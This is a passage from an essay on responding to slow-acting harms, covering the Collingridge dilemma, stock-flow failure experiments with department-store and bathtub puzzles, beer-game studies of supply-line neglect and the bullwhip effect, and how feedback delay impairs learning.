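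CFCs were also in wide use before scientists discovered the danger in the 1970s. Some countries restricted them in aerosol sprays later that decade, and an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Such figures depend on guesses about what would have happened without controls, but governments evidently could restrict a well-established product.

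A different objection is that knowledge may not improve with time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where political pressure leads people to resolve scientific uncertainty in favour of catching more fish. An industry can then overexploit a stock even where laws exist to prevent it. Waiting for more evidence may not help in such cases, because the problem is how people use it.

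Supporters of responsible innovation respond to the dilemma by involving the public and outside specialists in decisions while a design can still be changed. This could well have helped with asbestosis, because outsiders had relevant knowledge early, but it could not have revealed a cancer that nobody had yet linked to asbestos dust.

Collingridge's own answer was to keep decisions easy to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its *control cost*. Genus and Stirling explain that when people don't know this cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. He also wanted societies to keep several technologies available rather than depend on one, even if they lost some economies of scale. The European Environment Agency likewise favours fewer technological monopolies, and gives asbestos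 and CFCs as examples. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, so an alternative to asbestos was available.

The advice to make harms easy to correct is good, but it mostly shortens the time between noticing a harm and correcting it. If a disease appears forty years after people inhale a dust, a factory that is easy to change can protect those who have not yet inhaled it, but its design can't shorten the delay before the disease appears.

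Collingridge's advice also requires somebody willing to make the correction. He wanted monitoring and debate to continue even after a technology was entrenched, but according to Genus and Stirling he didn't say how to identify the affected people or give them influence over decisions. Asbestos workers and women factory inspectors were among the first to know that the dust was harmful, but they had no power to stop the use of asbestos.

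## Misjudging how stocks build up

People can misread even accurate figures on a harm because of stock-flow failure, as when a farmer mistakes a slower loss of soil for a recovery. Since 2000, researchers have tested for this mistake with simple puzzles, and most people have done badly on them. Researchers disagree about how much of the poor performance is due to the puzzles themselves.

### The bathtub rule

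Like the water in a bathtub, a stock rises whenever its inflow exceeds its outflow, falls whenever the outflow is larger, and stays level when the two are equal. If S is the stock, I the inflow and O the outflow, then

dS/dt = I − O

This equation does not depend on whether the inflow is rising or falling. Suppose a bath tap runs at 12 litres a minute, the open drain removes 5, and at the end of every minute someone turns the tap down by one litre a minute. After seven minutes the inflow has fallen by more than half, to 5 litres a minute. The bath has gained 28 litres by then and only now stops filling. To lower the water, the person would have to turn the tap down further.

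The standard puzzle replaces the water with shoppers in a department store. Participants see how many people enter and leave each minute, and have to say when the most entered, when the most left, and when the most and the fewest were inside. The entries and exits below come from a twelve-minute version in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008). That version gives no starting number, so the last column is calculated as if 20 people were already inside.

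| Minute | Enter | Leave | Inside at the end of the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 29 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 30 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | 30 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Entries peak in minute 4, when 14 people come in, but 12 people leave in the same minute, so the store gains only two. Entries then drop to 9 a minute, but the store keeps filling for two more minutes because fewer than 9 people leave each minute. It is fullest at the end of minute 6, stays at that level through minute 7, and empties after that.

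The store is emptiest at the end of minute 12. More people leave in minute 11 than in any other, and the store loses people fastest in minute 9, but 21 are still inside when minute 9 ends. Someone who knows the bathtub rule can find the fullest moment without adding anything up, by looking for where exits begin to exceed entries. Starting with 50 people instead of 20 would make every figure in the last column 30 higher but wouldn't change the timing.

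### How people did

In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub with graphs of its inflow and outflow, and asked them to sketch the water level. Cronin and colleagues report that fewer than half drew it correctly. They then ran a series of experiments to find out why.

The first experiment tested 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT, who had all taken calculus. The students saw a line graph of the number of people entering and leaving a store each minute over 30 minutes. About 95 percent could say when the most people entered and when the most left, so they could evidently read the graph. Only 44 percent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest. The next experiments tested possible explanations for this result.

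| Version of the puzzle | People tested | Right on fullest | Right on emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, 30 minutes | 173, MIT course | 44% | 31% |
| Line graph, 12 minutes | 63, MIT course | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph, 12 minutes | 64, MIT course | 69% | 55% |
| Table of numbers | 78, MIT course | 54% | 45% |
| Numbers in sentences | 59, MIT course | 47% | 42% |
| Store | 18, Carnegie Mellon | 22% | 17% |
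| Bathtub | 13, Carnegie Mellon | 23% | 31% |
| Two cars | 16, Carnegie Mellon | 38% | 31% |
| No incentive | 37, George Mason | 19% | 22% |
| Incentive, first attempt | 32, George Mason | 16% | 13% |
| No warm-up | 37, George Mason | 8% | 16% |
| After a warm-up | 37, George Mason | 27% | 38% |

Comparisons make the most sense within a university, since students in the MIT course generally did better than the others. The MIT students did not clearly improve when a shorter graph reduced the arithmetic, or when a table or paragraph replaced the graph. They did best with bar graphs. The advantage over line graphs was small enough to be due to chance, though it hints that presentation may matter somewhat.

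Familiar settings didn't clearly help either. In the version with cars, the flows are the speeds of two cars on the same road, and the stock is the distance between them. Drivers watch that distance constantly, and almost everyone has filled a bath. But each group had only 13 to 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a fairly large difference.

To test whether the students simply weren't trying, the researchers told 32 undergraduates that they could leave once they had answered everything correctly, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. This was a decent incentive, since the puzzle normally takes less than ten minutes, but they did no better on their first attempt than students without it. The researchers then told them which answers were wrong and let them try again. By the sixth attempt, 81 percent had found the fullest minute and 84 percent the emptiest, and nobody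 else succeeded before the hour ran out. Some of this improvement may have come from elimination rather than understanding, because a student who learns that minute 8 is wrong can try another minute.

The warm-up experiment is the strongest evidence that people misjudge how stocks build up. Thirty-seven undergraduates saw a store that starts empty, with ten people entering and five leaving every minute, and wrote down how many people were inside in each of the first five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time, which is the net gain per minute. In the puzzle that followed, about half of the students who got the warm-up right could say when the store was fullest, but none of the eighteen could.

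### The correlation heuristic

Writing 5 every time is an example of what Cronin and colleagues call the *correlation heuristic*, the assumption that a stock follows the shape of its inflow or net inflow (inflow minus outflow). People who reason this way expect the stock to be flat when the net inflow is flat and to peak when the net inflow peaks. In the group of 173, 29 percent thought the store was fullest in the minute when it gained the most people, and 30 percent thought it was emptiest in the minute when it lost the most. Under 4 percent chose the peak of entries as the fullest moment, so most had at least noticed that exits matter.

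Assuming that a stock follows the same pattern as its net inflow is understandable, because causes and effects often do rise and fall together. The assumption is exactly right when the net inflow grows exponentially, as e^(gt), because the stock then grows as e^(gt)/g, which has the same shape. Many economic quantities have grown roughly like this for long periods. For example, the American federal deficit and the national debt had a correlation of 0.8 between 1950 and 2005. But the debt falls only when the government runs a surplus, so someone who relied on that pattern would wrongly expect a smaller deficit to reduce it.

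To test this directly, the researchers gave 282 students in the MIT course graphs of people entering and leaving, without numbers, and asked them to draw how the number of people inside changed over time. Each student received one of eight patterns. Overall, 54 percent drew the right shape, ranging from 83 percent when both flows were constant to 19 percent when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71 percent copied the shape of the inflow or the net inflow.

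Some of these errors matter much more than others. In one pattern, the inflow rises steadily above a constant outflow, so the stock should curve upwards. Most of those who got it wrong drew a straight rising line. They would have underestimated how fast the stock was growing, but they knew it was growing. With a slow harm, the more dangerous mistake is to think that the stock is falling when it is still rising. One of the eight patterns tests for this with an inflow that declines throughout but reaches the level of the outflow only at the end. Forty-four percent of students drew the stock wrongly, but only a third of those drew a falling line, or about 15 percent of everyone who received that pattern. That is much less alarming than the overall failure rate, although people with less technical training might well do worse.

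The correlation heuristic doesn't explain all the errors either. With line graphs, 44 percent of the wrong answers about when the stock was highest named the minute with the largest net inflow. With tables, where that minute is harder to spot, the share was 3 percent, yet students did about as badly. In every format of that experiment, roughly half or more of the wrong answers were that the information given was insufficient to determine the answer.

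### Whether expertise and training help

Doctors often have to manage stocks, such as the fluid in a patient who can't drink, where the amount given through a drip has to balance the amount lost as urine. Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, gave 180 medical students and 180 other students the department store graph under one of six labels, four of them medical. The medical students did better overall, and 29 percent of them correctly answered the question about the highest level, compared with 13 percent of the other students.

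But their biggest advantage was on the original department store puzzle, where medical knowledge is no use. 69 percent of them identified when the store was fullest, compared with 27 percent of the other students. On the drip version, the figures were 33 percent and 3 percent, and both groups did very badly on the bone, blood sugar and body temperature versions. The blood sugar version may have been unfair to people who knew the subject, because it treated the hormones glucagon and insulin as the inflow and outflow, when the actual flows are of sugar and the hormones only affect their size.

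Medical students who had studied for longer did no better. The medical students averaged only a year and a half of medical education, so the results may not apply to experienced physicians. They also answered online, while the other students answered on paper, which makes the comparison between the two groups a little less reliable.

Teaching people directly about stocks and flows seems to work better. Sterman, in *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, studied an introductory MIT course in system dynamics, a method of modelling feedback, delays and accumulation. By the ninth class, the students had had two sessions, some reading and one assignment on stocks and flows. Sterman gave 167 of them the drawing test and compared their results with those of the 282 students who had taken it on the first day of the course a year earlier.

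Students who had taken the course had an error rate of 25 percent, compared with 46 percent for those who had not yet taken it. Of all students who had taken it, 13 percent copied the shape of a flow, compared with 33 percent of those who had not. The course helped most with flows that changed in a straight line, where the error rate was 15 percent instead of 46. On the hardest patterns, 41 percent still made errors. Success on the first-day puzzle didn't predict success on the later test, which suggests that the improvement wasn't confined to students who already understood the idea.

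This is a large effect for so little teaching, but the students took the test in the same classroom, a week after their assignment was due. Sterman notes that it is unclear how long the skill lasts or whether they would use it where nothing reminds them of the course.

Earlier studies of training had produced mixed results. In his review of them, Sterman describes a 90-minute crash course after which the average score on the simplest bathtub task rose from 36 to 54 percent. But about a third of the participants never took the second test, and they may have been the weaker ones. Booth Sweeney and Sterman's students had averaged 83 percent on the same task without training, so scores also depend a good deal on who takes the test and how hard the pattern is. In Pala and Vennix's study, students who took a system dynamics course improved on the department store puzzle but got worse at a manufacturing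 problem.

### The objection from task format

The main challenge to this research comes from Fischer and Degen's *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*. They argue that most people understand accumulation, but the format of the puzzles hides this. In their view, graphs and lists of figures lead people to look for the highest number or start calculating instead of thinking about how the flows relate. Correct answers about entries and exits don't show that people understand the graph well enough, because anyone can find the highest point on a line. Drawing a graph takes another skill, which the earlier experiments hadn't tested separately.

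The study included 277 people, some of them students at Heidelberg and others from the general population. Of these, 107 answered a question posed in words. One question described a leaking bath that had been filling for ten minutes and was now at a satisfactory level, and asked whether to open the tap further, leave it alone or close it a little to keep the level there. Closing it a little is correct because the level has been rising, and 98 percent chose that answer. The success rate was 90 percent for a question about a piggy bank and 70 percent for a harder one about carbon dioxide in the air.

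On graph problems, between 80 and 90 percent of the same people could say which way the stock would go, or how the flows would have to compare to produce a given result. When Fischer and Degen asked them to draw the answer they had just given, only 57 percent managed it. In one problem the inflow had to equal the outflow, and 22 percent drew two parallel lines with a gap between them. Many of them had presumably just stated the right answer in words, but a researcher who saw only the drawing would conclude that they didn't understand accumulation.

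Another 30 people read the department store figures in sentences. Forty percent of the answers were right when the text omitted the number of people inside at the start, and 80 percent when it gave that number as 32. The starting number makes no difference to the timing, but people seem to have wanted it. That may also explain why so many of the students tested by Cronin and colleagues said, understandably, that the answer couldn't be determined.

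One weakness of the objection is that the bath question may not require people to compare two flows, because they already turn the tap down when a bath has enough water. Fischer and Degen reply that their verbal problems have the same structure as the graphical ones, and that people did well even when the answer options didn't mention the outflow. Their reply is more convincing for the carbon dioxide question, which asked what happens to a stock after a specific cut in its inflow.

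Some of their results with graphs also support the other side. Giving people the starting number and a full line for the outflow raised success only from 16 to 40 percent. Fischer and Degen had expected people to copy shapes less when the puzzle itself showed a stock rising while its inflow fell, but people did equally badly either way. The warm-up puzzle also fits their view poorly, because about half the students failed it even though it gave the starting number and required no drawing.

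A later experiment ruled out one explanation based on format, that people can't see the relevant feature of the graph. Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, asked 957 people online to compare the areas between the entry and exit lines, which is how one finds the emptiest moment without calculating. Participants were right about 98 percent of the time. When they then answered the usual questions, only 18 percent found the fullest minute and 13 percent the emptiest, and those who were better at comparing areas did no better on these questions. They apparently didn't know that the areas were relevant.

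The wording of the questions may still contribute to the errors. The standard puzzle's questions are about a single minute, which may draw attention to peaks. Gonzalez and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Fischer and Gonzalez in which people made fewer errors when the questions were about the overall trend, and they call for more work on this.

Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021), in *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, describe two other studies in which people improved, one after a task that encouraged analytic thinking and the other after comparing problems whose stocks behaved alike. In their own study, 40 Turkish students of mathematics education thought aloud as they worked. The students had trouble reading the problem and with planning and monitoring their work, and they seem to have been worst at checking their answers.

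It therefore seems likely that most people can use the bathtub rule when a question brings it to mind, but that many don't think of it when they look at figures. If so, both sides are partly right. Which finding matters more depends on how people encounter the problem in practice. Official statistics usually come as charts and tables, so the harder format may be more realistic, even though few officials have to sketch a stock by hand.

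### Advisers, models and time

People who make large decisions have help that the participants in these experiments lacked. A finance ministry's spreadsheet adds each year's deficit to the debt, and a store manager can count the customers instead of inferring the number from how many enter and leave. A competent analyst can also project a stock's future path. The participants had neither an adviser nor a model, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a ministry gets such a projection wrong. They also only had to work out what a stock would do, not manage one over time.

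More time may help less than expected. The students who had an hour and a reason to finish early still needed an average of 4.6 attempts to answer both questions about the stock correctly, though they had no textbooks or colleagues to consult.

An analyst's projection is useful only if somebody asks for it and believes it. Cronin and colleagues report that many participants were highly confident in wrong answers and many expressed disbelief on learning of their mistakes. A minister with the same confidence might see no need for a projection, or might distrust one in which the debt keeps rising while the deficit falls. Voters might distrust it too. This is speculation, since none of these experiments looked at how people respond to advice. If Fischer and Degen are right about verbal formats, an adviser could take the easy precaution of explaining in plain words that the government is still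 borrowing more than it repays. Their experiment didn't test whether such an explanation changes what people decide.

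## Forgetting corrections already under way

Someone who understands how stocks build up can still control one badly if they forget corrections already under way. In the simplest delayed loop, subtracting those corrections from the error is enough to stop the stock from oscillating. Sterman used the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students about feedback, to study whether people do this.

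### The beer game

Four players run a simulated supply chain. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, every player receives any beer that has arrived, fills the incoming order as far as stock allows, and decides how much to order. Beer arrives at least four weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks for its production.

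Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week. A player who runs out builds up a backlog of unfilled orders, and each case of backlog costs $1 a week. The players in a team try to keep their total cost low, but they are not allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Everyone starts with 12 cases, and four cases a week flow down the chain. In week 5, customers start buying eight cases a week without warning, and they continue at that rate until the game stops at about week 36.

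Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 whose written records were accurate enough, which gave him 44 players, all MIT students or business executives. The games with the highest costs were slightly more likely to contain recording errors, so the ones he kept probably slightly overstate how well people played.

The average team spent $2,028. Sterman's computer simulation, which had no more information than the players and used a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, spent $204. The players' averages show where the money went:

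| Position | Largest weekly order | Week of largest order | Worst backlog | Largest stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 5 | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | 46 | 41 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | 45 | 49 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | 23 | 50 |

Weekly customer demand rose by four cases, but the factory's weekly orders rose by 28. Researchers call this growth in order swings from customers to factory the *bullwhip effect*. Stocks ran out at the retailer first and then further up the chain, and players responded by ordering more. Backlogs generally peaked between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, and within about five weeks most players had far too much.

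Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to 12 or fewer. Very few thought that their own decisions had caused the swings, and many said that better forecasts of customer demand would have helped. The other players had caused the surge and collapse in orders at the factory, though someone working there could reasonably have attributed it to customers. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped a player who ordered the same missing beer several times.

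### The ordering rule

Sterman's rule for managing a stock, in full, has a term for the supply line:

orders = expected losses + α(wanted stock − stock) + β(wanted supply line − supply line)

If the sum is negative, the player orders nothing. In the beer game, expected losses are the orders the player expects to receive, and a backlog counts as negative stock. As before, α is the share of the gap in stock the player tries to close each week, and β is how strongly the player responds to having too much or too little on order. If β equals α, the player counts a case on order as much as a case in stock. If β is zero, the player forgets every order until it arrives.

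Suppose a shopkeeper sells 40 crates a week and aims to keep 100 in stock. A burst pipe ruins 80 of them. Each order takes three weeks to arrive, and α is 0.5. Each week he takes in the delivery, makes his sales, counts what is left and places an order. When he orders, he normally has two earlier orders on their way, so his target supply line is 80 crates. The table compares the results, rounded to whole crates, when he ignores the supply line (β = 0) and when he counts it fully (β = 0.5).

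| Week | Order, β = 0 | Stock, β = 0 | Order, β = 0.5 | Stock, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 43 | 80 |
| 6 | 20 | 140 | 41 | 90 |
| 7 | 10 | 160 | 41 | 95 |
| 8 | 10 | 160 | 40 | 98 |
| 9 | 20 | 140 | 40 | 99 |
| 10 | 35 | 110 | 40 | 99 |

If he ignores the supply line, he orders 40 extra crates in each of the first three weeks, because the shelf looks just as empty each time. With another 20 in week 4, he has ordered 140 extra crates to fill a gap of 80. The stock peaks at 160, and then he cuts his orders so far that it falls to 55 in week 13. If he counts the supply line, he orders less each week and the stock never passes 100.

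Counting the supply line also lets him act faster. With α and β both at 1, he would order all 80 missing crates in week 1, and the stock would be back at 100 in week 4. If he kept α at 1 but ignored the supply line (β at 0), the stock would reach 260. Setting both to 1 also worked best in Sterman's simulations of the beer game.

Sterman estimated the rule's settings for each player from that player's orders. On average, the rule explained 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders. The ratio β/α, which is the share of the supply line that a player takes into account, averaged only 0.34. Five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of the supply line into account.

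Two factory players show how much it matters to account for the supply line. The one in a team called Grizzly ignored it and tried to close 65 percent of the gap every week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, this player's orders rose to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. The factory player in a team called Suds had a harder job, because the distributor's orders reached 50. But this player accounted for the whole supply line, tried to close only 35 percent of the gap each week, and cut orders before the backlog peaked. This factory's orders varied less than the orders it received.

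### One player with full information

The beer game hides a lot of information from players, so they could do poorly because they don't know enough. Sterman's *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* describes an experiment that removed this problem. Each of the 49 participants worked alone, with no time limit, and saw every variable on a screen. They included management and engineering students, economists, and executives experienced in investment decisions.

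Each participant ran the sector of a simulated economy that makes machinery and other capital goods, and decided in each two-year period how much new capacity to order. The sector started with 500 units of capacity, exactly enough to meet demand. Factories that make consumer goods ordered 450 units of capital each period, and the sector needed another 50 to replace the tenth of its own capacity that wore out. In the third period, orders from the consumer goods factories rose to 500 and stayed there. The sector then needed about 556 units of capacity to fill those orders and replace the roughly 56 units that would wear out each period.

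The score was the average gap between capacity and the production needed, so a lower score was better.

| Measure | Best possible | Average participant | Average without one extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 19 | 591 | 432 |
| First peak in capacity | 630 | 2,232 | 1,703 |
| Largest order in one period | 260 | 629 | 518 |

The best participant scored 78. Only four of the 49 participants got supply and demand back into balance within the experiment's 72 simulated years, although the best policy does so in ten.

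This system contains a reinforcing loop, because it takes machines to make machines. When participants ordered more capacity, their orders added to the demand they were trying to meet. In a typical case, the participant saw demand outrun capacity and kept ordering until the production needed reached 1,590 units, nearly three times what was necessary in the long run. Once capacity caught up, the backlog and most of the demand disappeared. The participant stopped ordering, but earlier orders kept arriving, and capacity passed 1,600. It then took 24 years to wear out, and the participant let it fall too far, which started a second cycle.

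Sterman estimated the ordering rule again and found that participants who reacted strongly to the gap and weakly to the supply line tended to have worse scores. In 27 of the 49 cases, the estimated weight on the supply line was zero or not statistically different from zero. He concluded that most participants ignored the supply line altogether, which is a little too strong, because some of those weights may not have been zero.

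Here too, the supply line is only part of the explanation. Sterman simulated the rule with the participants' average settings and got cycles much like theirs. When he kept those settings but cut the link between the participant's orders and total demand, capacity settled quickly and without swings. The average participant's habits would therefore have worked well in a system where demand did not depend on their own orders. This fits the mathematics of self-reinforcing harms, for which a much narrower range of responses works than for harms that merely persist.

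### Other explanations for the swings

Economists have a different explanation for the bullwhip effect, which is that managers cause it by acting sensibly. If customers suddenly buy more, a retailer may reasonably expect the increase to continue and order extra. Managers may also order in large batches, buy ahead when prices are low, or ask for more than they need when a supplier is rationing a product. The beer game excludes most of these causes, but its players had to guess future demand.

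Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that cause as well. They told 44 business students that customers would buy between zero and eight cases a week, with every number equally likely, and left this on the board throughout the game. In theory, players should then pass on the orders they receive unchanged. But orders became more variable at 82 percent of the steps from one player to the next, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. All 44 players gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. On average, an extra case in stock reduced a player's order by about a quarter of a case, while an extra case on order reduced it by 0.03 of a case.

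In a less formal version with 20 logistics professionals, many of whom knew the game, the swings grew at 75 percent of the steps. Showing everybody's stock to the whole team also helped a little. In a second group of 44 students who had this information, the swings grew at 69 percent of the steps, and the players further from the customer benefited most. But 42 of the 44 still underweighted the supply line, so the group probably did better because players could better anticipate what others would need.

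Players may also hoard because they don't trust the others to order sensibly. Croson, Donohue and colleagues tested this in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* by making the game almost trivial. Customers bought exactly four cases every week, all the players knew it, and a quiz confirmed that they understood. Every player started with the ideal stock of zero. A team would have had no costs if each player had ordered four cases every week. No team came close, and one factory player ordered 500 cases in a single week.

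Some players explained that they knew four was the right number but doubted that the others would stick to it, so they wanted a little extra. With no stock in the chain, a player could only get this by ordering more than four, which left the supplier short. The researchers then ran three more versions, each with 40 new participants:

| Version | Typical variation in orders | Share of the stock gap ordered each week | Share of the supply line counted |
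|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, known demand | 15.7 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Players also told the best rule | 5.4 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Told the rule, with three automated partners | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Constant, known demand, 12 cases of stock each | 3.8 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

These figures are medians, and the variation is the standard deviation of a player's weekly orders. The version with automated partners is most fairly compared with the retailers in the first version, who also received steady orders and whose figure was 3.9.

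Distrust therefore seems to make the swings worse, but it can't be the only cause. Even when the other three positions were automated and participants knew these would follow the best rule, 69 percent still departed from ordering four cases before anything had gone wrong. They also continued to neglect the supply line, even though the researchers had told them to count outstanding orders as part of their stock. This is the clearest evidence that the neglect is hard to remove by instruction alone.

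In all three modified versions, players tried to close a smaller share of the gap each week (a lower gain), although the differences could be due to chance. When Croson and colleagues simulated a chain of typical players from the first version, lowering this share from 0.47 to 0.28 cut the factory's first peak in orders from 16 cases to 10. People who can't keep track of the supply line can therefore do better by reacting less strongly.

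### Spare stock

The version with 12 cases of stock shows that a team can reduce the damage without correcting the players' mistake. The median team cost fell from $9,151 to $1,890, even though the players paid to hold the extra beer. With the extra stock, a small surprise no longer caused a backlog, so players probably felt less need to place a large order. Croson and colleagues compare this to a driver who leaves a large gap to the car in front and can ease off the accelerator instead of braking hard.

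Spare stock is worthwhile only if it costs less than the swings it prevents. In this game, a shortage cost twice as much per case as holding stock. Spare stock is harder to justify for fresh food or products made to order. A buffer could also delay recognition of a slow harm. For example, a farmer with deep topsoil can lose a lot of it before the harvest suffers.

### Whether players panic

Oliva, Abdulla and Gonçalves (2022) found in *Do Managers Overreact When in Backlog?* that players in backlog ordered less aggressively and became insensitive to how large the backlog was. This contradicts another possibility, that players overreact once they run out of beer because a backlog is expensive and annoys everyone further down the chain.

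*Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, an early draft of this research by Oliva and Gonçalves (2005), gives a possible reason. In 25 games with Harvard business students, players with a backlog passed on the latest order and added a fixed amount, whether they were five cases short or fifty. This is quite a good policy for someone who ignores the supply line, because it limits how often they reorder the same beer. In simulations, the player's costs were only 2.5 percent higher than under the best policy that used the same information. But the policy made orders slightly more variable, and the supplier had to bear the consequences.

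The draft also found no sign that retailers, wholesalers or distributors ordered less when more beer was on its way. Factory players did, at least partly, perhaps because their constant delivery time made outstanding orders easier to track. Oliva and Gonçalves argue that Sterman found some attention to the supply line in the other positions only because his method ruled out negative estimates. If they are right, his average of 34 percent is too high.

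These experiments support the view that supply-line neglect is a persistent cause of the swings. Distrust and strong reactions to small shortages probably contribute too, but panic during a large backlog seems not to.

### Real industries and simulated players

Sterman looked for the same pattern in American industrial production from 1947 to 1987. Materials output typically varied by about 10 percent around its trend, compared with 6.2 percent for consumer goods, and it rose and fell a few months later than consumer goods output. But output of intermediate goods varied by 6.3 percent, so nearly all of the increase came between intermediate goods and materials. These figures also can't show why output varied.

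Later evidence is similarly mixed. Croson and colleagues report that Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007) found the bullwhip effect mostly among wholesalers and in industries with little seasonal variation. They also cite work by Chen and Lee showing that whether researchers detect the effect can depend on the length of the period over which they add up orders. The effect therefore seems common in real supply chains but far from universal.

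People who order too much often have reasons other than forgetting what is already on the way. Cisco, a maker of network equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of stock after retailers had inflated their orders, according to Oliva and Gonçalves. A retailer who expects to receive only part of an order has a good reason to ask for more than it needs. Sterman blamed markets where firms don't know each other's plans, and didn't think that real managers forget what they have ordered. For example, each developer knows about their own office block, but nobody adds up all the blocks under construction.

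Researchers have recently begun to use language models as players. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats Croson and Donohue's two experiments with models in place of the students to test how well the models simulate people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) simulates players with different depths of reasoning, which experimenters can't control in humans. Such work can suggest explanations, but it is weak evidence about people until someone checks the results against human players.

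*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) instead treats the models as possible managers. It describes an "agent-driven bullwhip", in which the models' orders vary between runs even when demand and the state of the chain are the same. This variation differs from neglecting the supply line, but it could make that neglect more costly, because every unexplained change in orders is another disturbance the rest of the chain has to respond to.

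### How closely the game resembles a slow harm

The game most resembles problems where people repeat a correction that takes years to work. Suppose a country is 1,000 nurses short and training takes four years. If the government opens 500 extra training places every year until the shortage starts to ease, it will have 2,000 extra students before the first group graduates. A ministry could easily avoid this by counting the students already in training. It would be harder if hospitals, regional governments and immigration officials were all responding to the shortage separately.

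Governments correct many slow harms under different conditions from those in the beer game. A player can place a new order every week, whereas a legislature may return to a subject once in ten years, so it has fewer chances to order the same correction twice. A legislature can also repeal a law, while players can't cancel an order. Government departments have staff who can record what they have begun, and they have much more time than players who finish a game in 90 minutes. These differences suggest that the game exaggerates how often governments would overshoot.

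In other respects the game is easier than correcting a slow harm. Players see their stock exactly and at once, so there is almost no detection delay. They also know what they are aiming for and pay for their own shortages. With asbestos, recognizing the harm took decades, and the decision-makers were mostly not the people who became ill. Those conditions make it more likely that nobody responds for a long time. The beer game can't measure that risk because its players have every reason to act as soon as they run short. Its results therefore bear mainly on the premise that people will size and time their response well once they have decided to act.

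## Learning when outcomes arrive late

Most of the beer game players described so far played only once, so their mistakes may partly reflect inexperience. Early mistakes may not matter much if people improve with practice. How well they improve depends partly on how soon they see the results of their decisions.

### How delay interferes with learning

Delay makes it easy to attribute a result to the wrong action. Suppose a factory makes 100 machines a year with full maintenance. If the manager cancels maintenance for a year, his staff make 5 more machines that year, but breakdowns reduce output by 8 machines two years later, for a net loss of 3. To learn from experience, he cancels maintenance for two years, restores it for two, and repeats the cycle. Output is 105 in every year without maintenance and 92 in every year with it. He concludes that maintenance reduces output by 13 machines a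 year, and he becomes more certain of this with each repetition.

If he had cancelled maintenance four years in a row, he would have found his mistake, because output would have dropped to 97 in the third year and stayed there. But he had little reason to wait that long unless he already suspected a delay.

Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated this problem with four learning rules of varying sophistication for finding the best way to divide resources. All four reliably succeeded when the delay was short or absent, or when the simulated decision-makers judged its length correctly. When they misjudged it, learning slowed significantly. The simulation suggests that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the delay, which is a problem for learning about new harms because nobody yet knows how long their effects take to appear.

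Longer delays can also lead people to prefer strategies with rapid returns. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* found this effect in both general participants and experienced managers, in two experiments with a simulated service firm. The preference is harmful when the quick strategy isn't the best one, as in the factory manager's case.

Even a short delay can cause trouble. Alcohol passes quickly into the stomach but only slowly into the rest of the body, so a drinker who feels fine may already have had too much. *The Tragedy of Overshoots* (Moxnes, 2012) describes a simulator experiment in which high school students overshot an explicit target for blood alcohol by 86 percent on average. Real drinkers at least find out by the next morning that they drank too much, and many have a chance to drink less the following weekend.

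With longer delays, people get few trials in a career. Farmers need about three years to change the supply of beef and five to ten to increase the supply of apples, according to a passage quoted in *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students* (Turner, Goodman and colleagues, 2020). A farmer who waited for each result before deciding again would get about 13 tries at beef in a forty-year career, or four to eight at apples.

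That is very few if chance also affects the results. Suppose one method succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level would require nearly 400 tries of each.

Conditions may also change before the results arrive, as they did in the asbestos factories, so even a correct lesson can come too late to be much use.

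### Practice in a simulated market

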